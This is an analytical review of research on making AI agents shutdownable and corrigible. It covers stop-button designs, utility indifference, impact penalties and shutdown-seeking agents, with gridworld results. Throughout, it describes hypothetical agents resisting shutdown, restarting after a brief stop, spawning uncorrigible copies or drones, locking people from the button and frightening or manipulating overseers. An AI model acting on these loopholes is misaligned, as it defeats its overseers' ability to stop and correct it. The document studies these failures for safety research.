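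The transformed agent still values each action as if no update will take effect, so it would start the unattended furnace too. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't ensure that shutdown is harmless or that people have the information they need to request it. Designers would have to build both into the original goal.

Hudson also lets each agent reject updates to its subagents, meaning the agents it creates and any that those create in turn, so it needn't build a disobedient one to avoid updates. A penalty larger than any possible gain then discourages it from building agents that aren't corrigible. This assumes that designers can tell which actions create such agents, and Armstrong met the same difficulty in trying to define a subagent. Hudson notes that the agent would accept losses as large as the penalty to avoid it on a technicality.

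Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile shut the agent down 90 per cent of the time unless it pressed a button to disable the tile. One tile represented a proper shutdown command and the other an improper one, and the agent was supposed to disable only the improper tile. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted proper shutdown in 89.06 per cent of cases when both tiles were active and 92.19 per cent when only the proper one was, about as often as the command came. All the other agents accepted it in less than 10 per cent of cases. An agent that couldn't refuse commands often learned to disable the proper tile instead.

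The comparison may make the transformation look better than it is. One of the other agents received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, so it should have accepted, but it did so in 9.38 per cent of cases. All the agents had practised for 512 episodes in which they always refused shutdown, and then had 1,024 episodes to learn a different behaviour. The results therefore depend partly on how quickly each agent learned to accept shutdown, as well as on which choice gave it more reward.

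In the second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for picking any fruit, but picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made it pick only ripe ones. Where fruit was most plentiful, the transformed agent accepted the update 97.67 per cent of the time, compared with 5.13 per cent for a standard agent. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision, picking an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent. An agent given a large reward for accepting did so 96.41 per cent of the time, but it often ignored a ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised one. Hudson describes these results as preliminary and has not tested the method on language models.

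### No preference between long and short lives

Compensation works only if it makes the two outcomes exactly equal, as in the car factory example. Any small improvement to either outcome breaks this kind of indifference. Thornley distinguishes it from a preferential gap, which can survive such an improvement. For example, someone with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream may still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

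Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between any two lives of different lengths, where a life runs until shutdown. The agent still has preferences between lives of the same length, which makes it useful. It might prefer making nine paperclips to making five before a shutdown on Tuesday, but no number of paperclips would make it prefer a shutdown on Wednesday to one on Tuesday.

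In practice, lacking a preference means choosing at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents to do this in nine gridworlds containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They ran each agent through the same world 64 times in a row and multiplied its reward for collecting coins by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where i is the number of the current run, N is how often the agent has already chosen a life of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ was 0.9. With two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long life in its first two runs gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again and about 1.11 times for choosing the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as possible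 in whatever time it has.

Thornley and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for the reward, and report that their agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary how long they ran before shutdown. Training took only slightly longer than with an ordinary reward. Carissa Cullen and colleagues later trained deep reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds and report near-optimal results on both measures (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

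Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between long and short lives wouldn't resist shutdown, even though its random choices might suggest it would resist half the time. Outside the gridworld, no action guarantees a life of a particular length; actions only change the probabilities. The researchers argue that, under some further conditions, the trained agent would never give anything up to change those probabilities, and resisting shutdown nearly always means giving something up. The gridworld agents never faced uncertain choices of this kind, so this part of the case is supported only by argument.

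Hudson objects that such an agent could give far too much weight to very unlikely events, because it is supposed to ignore how likely it is to run for any given length of time. It might choose a plan that does slightly worse over the next few years but enormously better in the unlikely event that the agent runs for a century. Hudson expects this to make the agent either much less useful or no longer corrigible. Thornley's target is also narrower than corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, because it doesn't require the agent to repair a shutdown button that breaks or to make sure that the agents it builds obey the button.

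## The counterfactual stop button and the restart after shutdown

Utility indifference pays the agent so that a press of the button costs it nothing. *Stop button*, which tailcalled posted in 2021, uses no payment and instead changes the worlds in which the agent's plan earns its score. In one imagined world, somebody tries to press the stop button whatever the agent does. In the other, nobody ever tries. The follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, writes the score as

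U = B_s + V_f

B means the button goes down and the AI shuts off, perhaps within a minute. V is the score for the original goal, which may be unsafe. B counts only in the world where people want a stop (s), and V counts only in the world where they don't (f).

Suppose V is worth up to 10 and B is worth 1 (both numbers are invented). An agent that welds a cover over the button loses the 1 it could have had in the first world and gains nothing in the second, where nobody was going to press the button. An agent that immediately presses the button itself gets the 1 but gives up the 10. Frightening or soothing people changes neither term, because the formula fixes what they want. According to tailcalled, the agent is in effect permanently 50 per cent uncertain about whether it should stop, and people's behaviour is its source of information.

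The formula fixes people's wishes rather than the state of the button, which affects what the agent treats as a sign to stop. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI that ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the press. If somebody leaves the button on the floor, this AI won't avoid standing on it. In an example given with *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a coin flip determines whether the button will go down, and the agent should make a paperclip if it will and a staple if it won't. An agent that stipulates the button's state has the same problem here, because it learns nothing from the coin. In tailcalled's design, a shout, an outstretched hand and a press all follow from the wish, so each is a sign that the agent should stop, and the agent even has a reason to keep the button within reach.

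The post sketches how to train such an agent but includes no experiment. The agent would practise in a learned simulator with one model for physics and another for people, connected only through people's bodies. Designers would replace the model of people with one in which people want to press the button, and adjust the agent towards B, or with one in which people never want to, and adjust it towards V. The substitute people would have to behave as real people do when they want to stop a machine, or the agent might learn to stop only for very specific and unnatural behaviour. One commenter could not follow the description well enough to build even a toy version. In reply, tailcalled suggested a gridworld where the simulated human seeks reward, with some random exploration, and the designer makes the reward for pressing the button positive or negative.

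### What the score counts

*Stop button* gives rough values of both terms for fourteen imagined outcomes, including these:

| What happens | B_s | V_f |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does its job well and nobody stops it | High | High |
| The AI does its job well and people stop it anyway | High | High |
| People trust the AI so much that they destroy the button | Low | High |
| The AI makes the world into paperclips, including the people who try to stop it | Low | High |
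| The AI starts making the world into paperclips, people press the button and it stops, with no casualties | High | High |
| The same, but with some casualties | Medium | High |
| The AI stops when people press the button, but its drones carry on and eventually kill everyone | High | High |
| Hostile aliens press the button and take over | High | Low |
| The AI keeps the aliens from the button, but would press it for any human who wanted a stop | High | High |

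V_f can be high even when people stop the AI, because it measures what the AI would have achieved if nobody had wanted to stop it. B_s is low when people destroy the button out of trust, because anyone who changed their mind could not stop the AI. The AI therefore has a reason to argue for keeping the button, and it does so in another of the fourteen outcomes.

The drones are the worrying case because they kill everyone and B_s still stays high. It stays high because the AI has already shut down and B requires nothing more of it. A few casualties, by contrast, lower B_s to medium, presumably because the dead can no longer ask for a stop.

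The post also lists several side effects of the design. People might trip on the way to the button, so the agent has a reason to build an elaborate system that watches for any sign that they want to press it. It also has a reason to keep people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death, since a dead person can't reveal a wish to stop it. Taken literally, "no human wants to press the button" requires all of humanity to agree that the agent may run. Limiting the formula to people nearby leaves open what happens when nobody is nearby.

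The agent also doesn't try to please people in order to avoid a press, because the formula treats their wish to press as outside its control. Anything people want from it has to be part of V. The original goal may also give the agent reasons to hide what it is doing, so people might not ask for a stop when they should. *Human Control* (2023) treats this as a separate requirement and says the agent should ensure that people are vigilant, as well as obey them. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they can expect more harm than good from letting the agent continue. tailcalled considered stipulating that everybody trusts the AI, so that it would gain nothing by manipulating their trust, but thought trust would be much harder to define than an attempt to press a button.

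### Learning which world is the real one

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, questioned the design at length in the comments. He imagined an agent that is setting up a machine to kill everyone when people notice and want to stop it. The agent locks the doors to the button. It reasons that people want to stop it because of what they have seen, while its objective refers only to wishes that somebody has stipulated. Soares couldn't see how people's wishes could make the agent stop without also giving it a reason to influence those wishes.

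tailcalled answered that training would discourage the locked doors. The simulator would first run the agent's own plan, lair and all, and then make people want to stop it. If people already want to stop it, stipulating that they do changes nothing. An agent that locked the doors would therefore lose B in training, even when people had obvious reasons to object. To escape this, it would have to tell a stipulated wish from an ordinary one, and tailcalled thought it had no way to do so.

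Soares also noticed that the agent could build a copy of itself with no connection to the button, press its own button, and leave the copy to pursue V. At first, tailcalled said this incentive was weak because no human tries to press the button in the world where V counts, so the copy protects only against accidents and other non-human presses. Later in the thread, tailcalled said the unconnected second AI was the proposal's main flaw, because two machines would probably pursue V more efficiently than one and the score doesn't require the second to stop.

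Soares's most persistent objection was that the agent would frighten people to find out which world it was in. If they ran for the button, the agent should shut down. If they stayed calm when people would normally run, the agent would infer that a stipulation was holding them back, and it could pursue V without worrying about shutdown. Finding this out early would take fewer resources than preparing for both cases until late in the day.

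In response, tailcalled said that people in the simulator would sometimes start calm and want a stop later, so a calm reaction wouldn't settle the question. Soares replied that this created a different problem. Suppose the agent expects people's wishes to change decisively at some unknown time, with an even chance that this happens within a year. In its first few days, it would resist shutdown because the wishes that count probably haven't appeared yet. After twenty years, it would obey because it would be almost certain that the change had happened. Then tailcalled redefined the worlds so that s covered every history in which somebody tries to stop the AI at some point, and f only those in which nobody ever does.

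Soares thought a very similar argument worked against the new version. The agent would pick up a human and scare them, to bring out any wish for shutdown as quickly as possible. tailcalled thought that frightened people might hide their wish until it was safe to act on it, so the agent would do better to make the button easy to reach. But tailcalled granted that some manipulation might help the agent. It could pretend it was about to put the button out of reach, so that anyone who wanted to press it would hurry, though this would work only once.

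Soares then sketched a version in which chance alone determines how strongly people want a shutdown at each moment, and the agent should stop if that desire ever passes a threshold. He said he couldn't break it in thirty seconds, which he counted as progress. But tailcalled pointed out that, given unlimited time, the desire would almost certainly pass the threshold, so the agent would press the button immediately.

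### Stopping once and starting again

While trying to guess Soares's argument, tailcalled had thought of another way for the agent to maximise the score. The agent arranges to start again after a shutdown, then shuts down immediately. The shutdown fulfils B, and after restarting, the agent can spend the rest of its time on V without needing to stay corrigible.

The invented values from before show why the agent gains from this. Suppose that watching for people who want to stop the agent, and keeping them able to do so, lowers V by 0.5 and still misses 2 per cent of requests, while arranging a restart lowers V by 0.1.

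| Plan | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop immediately, for good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Watch for requests and obey them | 0.98 | 9.5 | 10.48 |
| Stop immediately, then restart | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |

The designers want the third plan, which is better than never stopping. The restart is better still, because the agent presses its own button in both worlds and doesn't have to find out what people want. If people want a stop, it has already earned B, and if they don't, it loses only 0.1 from the interruption. The restart stays the best plan as long as the agent loses less than 0.52 from it, the amount it would lose by watching and missing some requests.

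Making B more valuable doesn't help. If B is worth 10, watching and obeying scores 19.3 and restarting scores 19.9. The gap grows from 0.42 to 0.6 because each missed request now lowers the score by more, and the agent that restarts never misses one.

The agent has already been rewarded for shutting down, so it gains nothing by obeying a person who runs to the button after the restart. By the formula, it gains nothing by fighting that person either, because V counts only where nobody tries to stop the agent. But it has no reason to keep the button working, and it has a weak reason to remove it, since a falling object could press the button in the world where V counts. If the agent has already taken the button apart for materials, the person can't press it.

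The flaw is that B requires the AI to be off within a minute or so, but not to stay off. tailcalled had chosen this wording partly to avoid rewarding an agent for hurrying people to the button. Thornley's first condition for a shutdownable agent, that it shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't specify how long it stays off either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with shutdown requests in general and restricts the problem to specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing such requests, because an agent might rightly encourage its own shutdown before a catastrophe. Its rule against preventing requests still wouldn't exclude the restart, because the agent doesn't prevent any requests.

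Another commenter imagined a similar scenario on a larger scale, in which pairs of AIs repeatedly press each other's buttons and restore each other from copies until they have converted almost all of the Earth into more such pairs. tailcalled answered that B doesn't count presses and depends only on whether this AI's button was pressed and this AI shut off. That removes the reason for endless presses, but it also means that a single brief shutdown is enough.

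*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove once it has finished its tasks. The paper claims, among other advantages, that shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives. Being off at a particular moment probably is easy to define, and an AI with no other goal would have no reason to restart. But tailcalled's agent has another goal, so the definition also has to cover what happens after the shutdown.

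### Whether an impact measure was what was missing

When describing the restart, tailcalled attributed the flaw more to "the lack of proper impact measure" than to the counterfactuals. There is a good case for this, because the restart doesn't involve manipulating anyone or blocking the button, which are the problems the stipulated wishes were meant to solve. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* separates two tasks. The first is to find a goal that makes an agent shut down harmlessly. The second is to combine that goal with the agent's normal goal, so that a switch determines which one the agent pursues and the agent has no reason to influence the switch. tailcalled worked on the second task and used B as a stand-in for a solution to the first.

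Arbital had also warned that an agent could satisfy a shutdown goal while something else pursued the agent's previous goal. The drones and the unconnected copy are failures of this kind. The restart differs only in that the same AI resumes the previous goal after a pause.

But designers could prevent the plain restart by requiring a longer shutdown, without measuring impact. Suppose B counts only if the agent stays off for a year, and a year's delay lowers V by 1. Stopping and restarting then scores 10, less than the 10.48 for watching and obeying. Building a copy still works, however. If building one lowers the score by 0.3, the agent can stay off forever and still score 10.7.

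Requiring the AI to stay off permanently creates the opposite problem. *Shutdown utility function* warns that an agent might build a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure nobody ever switches the original back on by accident. It also treats harmless shutdown as a special case of low impact. So tailcalled's diagnosis fits the wider group of failures better than it fits the restart, which a badly chosen time limit is enough to cause.

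The counterfactuals also create part of the agent's incentive to restart. A single plan has to score well in two worlds, and checking which world it is in lowers the agent's score. Restarting does well in both with only a small penalty. If watching for a request carried no penalty and never missed one, obedience would score 11, which is 0.1 more than restarting. An agent that knew it was in the world where people want a stop would have no reason to restart, because V doesn't count there.

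One variation would reward the agent at every moment, both for being ready to stop and for making progress on V. A restarted agent would then have to stay stoppable to keep getting the full reward. tailcalled considered a reward of this kind for other reasons, and worried that the agent would ignore past attempts to press the button, so that somebody who stopped it yesterday might have to stop it again today.

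Whether the agent obeys also depends on the size of V. With these numbers, obeying beats never stopping only while the agent loses less than 0.98 by it. If V were worth 100 and the losses grew in proportion, the agent would lose 5 by watching and would do better to ignore everyone. A commenter raised a related worry about false alarms: an agent with a lot of V at stake might disable anything that could shut it down, before it was sure that people wanted it to stop. tailcalled agreed that designers would have to balance the two terms against the harm from each kind of mistake.

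### When people react to the agent

Other objections concern the counterfactuals themselves, and an impact measure would not address them. In training, the agent's actions don't affect whether people want to stop it, whereas in the real world people want to stop an AI because of what it does. Soares argued that a capable agent would notice the difference and conclude that it was no longer in training. Its objective depends on someone stipulating whether people want to stop it, and outside training nobody does. What it learned in training might then have little influence on what it does.

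In tailcalled's view, if people's wish to stop the AI never depended on its behaviour in any training episode, a neural network would learn to treat that wish as an exception to ordinary psychology. Soares replied that training also produces general abilities, which the agent can use in ways nobody rewarded. For example, evolution gave people intelligence and a liking for sex, and they invented condoms, though evolution never selected them for doing so. He argued that an agent good enough at science to be useful would find the exception very strange and look for the cause. He distrusted any scheme that depends on an AI failing to work out a true fact.

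Acting on a false assumption also makes the agent easy to exploit, as with Wentworth and Lorell's two-part AI. Soares pointed out that anyone could win its money by betting that people would want to shut it down once it started acting frighteningly. In tailcalled's version, somebody offers the AI a $100,000 bet on whether it can do something very unsafe without being shut down. The AI expects to lose only if people happen to want to stop it anyway, so the offer looks like money for doing the unsafe thing.

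Soares nevertheless thought the proposal had the core of a good idea, because an agent that assumes it can't affect people's wish to stop it has no reason to deceive them about its aims. He considered it nearly equivalent to an unpublished design that his colleagues already knew, in which a hidden variable outside the physical world determines whether the AI should stop. That AI acts as if the variable were true once the button is pressed, without treating the button as evidence about the variable. tailcalled's agent does treat the button as evidence, which gives it a reason to keep the button, but it must hold a false belief about its own influence. Soares thought this made the design more brittle.

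In the thread, tailcalled admitted underestimating the gap between training and reality. What an agent has learned can fail even in a situation that was fairly probable in training. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, thirty heads in a row is the single most likely sequence of thirty flips. But after that sequence, a rule that estimates the coin's bias from the flips so far would put the chance of tails at zero.

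The follow-up post develops this concession. "A human wants to stop the AI" could mean now, in an hour or next year, so the original formula was incomplete. The corrected version averages over many ways in which people might want a stop, S, and many ways in which they might not, F:

U = E_{s∼S}[B_s] + E_{f∼F}[V_f]

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* still describes this approach as workable for a stop button under some conditions. The agent shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, so it sees very little evidence that people are reacting to it. The stop signal is also a single bit that nobody can take back.

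The post's example of a harder case is an AI that chooses the food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designer secretly picks a dish, such as pizza or chili, the simulated people spontaneously say that they want it, and the agent earns its reward if they get it. The agent listens to people because what they say is its only evidence about the secret dish. Real people, however, would object to a dish right after the agent suggested it. If this happened repeatedly, the agent could work out that its suggestions were causing the objections. The objections would then give it no evidence about a secret dish, and it would have no reason to respect them.

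An agent could learn to ignore such patterns, but training gives it little reason to ignore long ones. Suppose that in the simulator, people's wishes happen to change after one in ten of the agent's suggestions (an invented figure). Five such coincidences in a row would have a 1 in 100,000 chance, so an agent that decided after the fifth that people were reacting to it would lose almost no reward in training. At a real meetup, it might hear five objections in an evening. tailcalled concluded that the approach "gets exponentially worse" once people need continuous control or have more to communicate than a single stop signal.

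*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* considers several repairs. Scoring the agent on the worst case instead of the average would stop it from neglecting rare situations, but the worst cases would probably be too extreme for it to learn anything useful from them. Making the simulated people more realistic would mean letting them react to the agent, which could then influence their wishes again. tailcalled ruled out any compromise that left the agent even partial control.

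The remaining idea is to let the simulated people react realistically but have the training ignore the agent's influence on those reactions. Write u(p, π) for the score of policy p among people who are reacting to policy π. Training would look for a policy π that does at least as well as any other p while the reactions to π stay fixed. Adjusting π step by step might make it worse, or send it back and forth forever, because each change to π also changes how people react. So tailcalled considered maximising

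u(π, π) − max_p u(p, π)

instead. This is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when no other policy would do better among people reacting to π. But it rewards the agent for the difference between two scores, where the original objective rewarded the score itself, and tailcalled wasn't sure what else that would change. The post describes none of these ideas as scalable so far, and suggests that one or more entirely separate pieces are still missing.

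## Adding a limit on impact to a shutdown objective

In the discussion under *Stop button*, tailcalled suggested two ways to bring an impact measure into the formula B_s + V_f, which rewards the agent for shutting down where people want a stop and for its original goal where they don't. One is to add a penalty for the agent's impact in the world where people want a stop. The other is to drop B and keep only the penalty. With I for impact and w for the penalty weight, the formulas are

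U = B_s − wI_s + V_f (penalty added)

U = −wI_s + V_f (penalty in place of B)

tailcalled expected that replacing B would give better results if there were a good impact measure, but would still fit a physical off-switch, as on any dangerous machine.

Either formula could remove the incentive to shut down briefly and restart. With the earlier invented values, watching for requests and obeying them scored 10.48, and restarting scored 10.9. Suppose that when people want the agent to stop, it has an impact of 5 if it keeps pursuing V, but an impact of only 1 before somebody stops it if it obeys. If the penalty is added with a weight of 0.2, obeying scores 10.28 and restarting scores 9.9. If the penalty replaces B, a brief shutdown earns nothing in itself. Restarting then scores 8.9, less than the 9 for never stopping, and obeying scores 9.3.

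These sums assume that we can calculate the impact I, which requires a baseline. If the baseline is a world where nobody ever turned the agent on, the impact includes whatever a restarted agent, a copy or a fleet of drones does after the shutdown. But it also includes the useful work the agent did before anyone asked it to stop. If the agent built a hospital in March and people ask it to stop in June, the hospital counts against it. The agent then has a reason to do less useful work, or to demolish the hospital when the request arrives.

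The penalty could instead be based on a comparison with a world in which the agent does nothing after the shutdown request. The hospital stands in both worlds, so it adds no penalty. But drones that the agent launched in May and a timer that will restart it the next morning are also present in both, so the agent can avoid a penalty for them by setting them up before the request.

Designers might prefer a baseline in which everything the agent started stops when it does, except that they would want the hospital's heating to stay on while the drones stop. They would therefore have to specify which of the agent's creations should stop. Armstrong had the same problem when he tried to define a subagent.

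The result also depends on the deviation measure. Without the penalty, leaving a copy behind and staying off forever scored 10.7. If I includes the copy's effects, the penalty lowers this to 9.7, and the agent does better to obey. If I measures only what the original agent could achieve, the copy can act without increasing I, and leaving a copy may still be the best plan.

### A test that includes what happens after shutdown

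*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives a definition that can be used to test these designs. Its running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. When a user asks it to stop, it might open a new chat window and carry on there.

In their model, the agent acts, a person may request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to comply. H = 0 means the person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent and any subagents have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the person, with 0 as neutral. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions, called obedience, vigilance and caution.

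Obedience is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so the agent and its subagents always shut down on request, even in situations where the person would not normally make one. Vigilance, as before, means that the person requests shutdown whenever they should, and the agent has to ensure this. Caution is

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where U_{S=0} is the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down. Without this condition, an agent could make itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause a disaster, even a vigilant person would have a reason to leave it on.

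Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 for the person. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop and it does. The agent therefore does at least as well as if it always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

An agent that restarts and does serious harm fails this test, however designers define shutdown. If S = 0 requires the agent to stay off, an agent that restarts has disobeyed. If S = 0 requires only a minute off, the agent is obedient but not cautious, because U_{S=0} includes everything it does after the restart. The same reasoning applies to drones that keep flying.

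However, caution is a condition on total value, so it rules out harm only when the harm outweighs the good. Suppose an agent cures a disease, which is worth 100, then shuts down and leaves behind drones that do 60 worth of harm. The total is 40, so the agent still counts as cautious. Only a definition of shutdown that includes the drones would rule this out. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap for manipulation, since an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power.

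They consider how to define shutdown an important and neglected question. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the AI had already handed its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These aims can conflict because a responsible handover might require leaving some systems running.

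Carey and Everitt also apply their definition to earlier designs. The closest to tailcalled's is the intervention-based alternative to utility indifference, though in their version the intervention sets the shutdown request instead of the button. They prove that this design is shutdown instructable if an obedient policy exists and if, with a large enough penalty for not shutting down, the best policies already ensure vigilance and caution. So the proof establishes obedience but assumes vigilance and caution. An impact penalty could help with caution, and they suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. But nothing in tailcalled's formula ensures vigilance.

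Utility indifference passes only a weaker version of the test, which requires obedience only in situations that actually arise. Even then, Carey and Everitt have to assume that the agent can still obey, whatever it did earlier. That assumption fails if the agent has built a subagent that nobody can stop.

They also propose an algorithm that passes by construction, because it maximises success at the task subject to all three conditions. However, the agent would need the person's true utility function to check vigilance and caution exactly. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it instead.

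### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives because a single reward can't produce corrigibility in every environment. His proof uses environments where being off has zero value, the agent can overwrite its rewards with larger ones, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward.

The design is for a game in which the agent can turn itself off, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or carry out the action immediately, which disables the off-switch.

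| Objective, in order of priority | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or turning itself off |
| Access to the off-switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 0 if the expected values of the auxiliary functions are the same as if the agent had done nothing, otherwise down to −1 |
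| Task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease from top to bottom and also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero.

Suppose B is 1, c is 0.1, and the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 68 on deference and gains at most 67, made up of 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task. It can't gain anything on the switch by acting, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. The agent therefore waits. A lie would lose it 44 and gain it at most 23. Even the smallest measurable impact would lose it 2.1, slightly more than the 2 it could gain on the task.

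Under Nayebi's single-round theorem, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no measurable impact. The agent pursues its task only within those limits. The result doesn't depend on the person judging well, because the agent earns its score for deference whatever the person decides.

This ranking removes the trade-off that let earlier agents break eggs to make an omelette. If breaking eggs changes any auxiliary function, the value of the omelette cannot make up for it. Nayebi suggests that designers could ignore impact below a threshold, but they would then have to decide how much impact is acceptable, as they do when choosing a penalty weight.

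Nayebi also uses Carey and Everitt's test. The theorem establishes obedience, but he assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless. Caution in *Human Control* depends on the agent's own policy. Nayebi's version is weaker because it averages the value of immediate shutdown over the possible starting states, before the agent has done anything. An agent that spends a year building drones and then shuts down could satisfy his version and fail the one in *Human Control*. His other objectives would have to stop it from building the drones.

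For longer games, Nayebi rules out restarts and disobedient subagents partly by definition. Once the agent is off, the rules of the game keep it off. Creating another agent is a separate action called "spawn", and every agent created this way has the same five objectives. The theorem assumes that these subagents are corrigible rather than deriving this from the first agent's preferences. An agent that can write files might also assemble a program without using "spawn". The overseer could refuse to approve this, but only if they recognised what the program would do.

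The theorem for T rounds limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact. That chance is at most

ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where γ is the discount factor, ε combines the errors in learning the objectives and in planning, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With no errors, the chance is zero.

But the theorem also requires every gap to be larger than 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of these gaps is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, which is always less than α₄, while W is always more than 4α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The benefits of building a subagent or setting a restart timer come later, so the theorem does not cover the far-sighted agents that have the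 most to gain from these actions.

The limit is also loose when there are errors. With γ at 0.05, the sum in brackets is 168,421 after five rounds, so even tiny errors make the limit meaningless. Another part of the theorem uses a scale from 0 to 1 for people's loss of control. Even if the agent never lies, never acts without approval and never has a measurable impact, the theorem limits the chance of almost complete loss over ten rounds only to about 95 per cent. The guarantee that people benefit overall is informative only if the agent's worst safe round is worth at least as much as the best possible single round.

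The results above concern agents that have Nayebi's objectives. No general procedure can vet a hacked agent. Suppose such an agent runs some program and disables its off-switch if the program ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent will misbehave means predicting whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Nayebi shows that adding existing oversight methods, such as having AIs debate each other, doesn't remove this barrier.

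Inspectors can check a fixed number of steps without seeing the model's weights or its users' data. But an agent would pass a 1,000-step check if its subagent started work on step 1,001.

### Agents whose only goal is to be off

The AI that Goldstein and Robinson propose has no reason to restart, since shutdown is its only final goal. One barrier they suggest is keeping the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, which people open once the AI has done enough work. If the AI learns to break codes, it opens the safe itself and shuts down, which also warns people that it has acquired a dangerous ability.

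With most goals, an AI can keep taking precautions after it has succeeded. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips might count them again, or make more in case it miscounted. An AI whose goal is to shut down has to take any precautions beforehand, because it can't act once it is off. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that disempowers humanity first, so that nobody can interfere with its shutdown. They think trying to shut down directly would be more reliable, because people might resist an attempt to disempower them. People who noticed the attempt could also let the AI shut down.

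They distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An AI that seeks temporary shutdown might set up defences so that people can't permanently disable it while it is off, especially if it also has a goal such as making paperclips. This is similar to the restart loophole. An AI that seeks permanent shutdown has less reason to prepare defences.

However, training might not produce the goal of shutting down permanently. If an AI receives a reward every time it shuts down, it might learn to maximise the number of shutdowns, which requires a restart after each one. It might instead come to value pressing the shutdown button, and disconnect the wires so that it can press the button and stay on. An AI that regarded its copies as part of itself might destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

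Goldstein and Robinson also consider an AI that must make paperclips before people will shut it down. It might build other AIs to help, and those might not seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the first AI would have the same reasons as people to worry about dangerous subagents, so it would probably build ones that seek shutdown. But unlike people, this AI expects to be off and not to have to live with what it builds. It has a reason to avoid subagents that might interfere with its shutdown, but no reason to avoid a subagent that makes the paperclips on time and causes trouble later.

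Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes shutdown as a failsafe on top of other safety methods. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and it should do its ordinary task only if it fails to shut down. This matters for the restart because Conitzer's AI, unlike tailcalled's, gains nothing from its task once it has shut down, as long as it follows the instruction as written. He worries that an AI trained to complete every objective might instead put off its shutdown until it had finished the task, and might change the world a great deal in the meantime.

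Conitzer also worries about what an AI might do to make sure it shuts down. It could create other powerful AIs to check that it was off, delay until conditions were ideal, or rearrange the world so that its main plan and its backup plans would all work. It could also shut itself down by blowing up the world. He would therefore tell the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, without much influence on anything else. An impact measure would help, because it could define what counts as pressing the button and doing nothing else.

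To make the quick route easy as well, Conitzer puts the AI inside two sandboxes, or barriers that limit its access to the outside world. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just beyond it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Every dangerous ability should give the AI an easy way through the inner sandbox. For example, an AI that gained free access to the internet could shut down by visiting a particular website. An AI that understood people well enough to manipulate them could get through the inner one by solving puzzles about what people think, which designers would make easier than manipulation.

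Shutdown-seeking agents do surprisingly well on Carey and Everitt's test of vigilance, which they fail only if people don't request shutdown when they need to. People may request it more often than necessary, so an agent that frightens them into extra requests still passes, though it could do harm in other ways. Soares and colleagues' main objection to such an agent was that it would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might, for example by producing disturbing pictures when people asked for cute ones. They suggest responding by slowly reducing its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone, so that doing its job becomes a better way to get shut down.

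Obedience and caution are harder to satisfy. Obedience requires the AI's subagents to stop when it does, and neither proposal guarantees this. An AI that causes damage in order to shut down may fail caution. Conitzer notes that an AI could also fail caution by finding a way to turn itself off after people have depended on it for years. To avoid this, he suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. Both proposals pass the test if the AI leaves nothing running, shuts down without doing harm, and people can manage without it.

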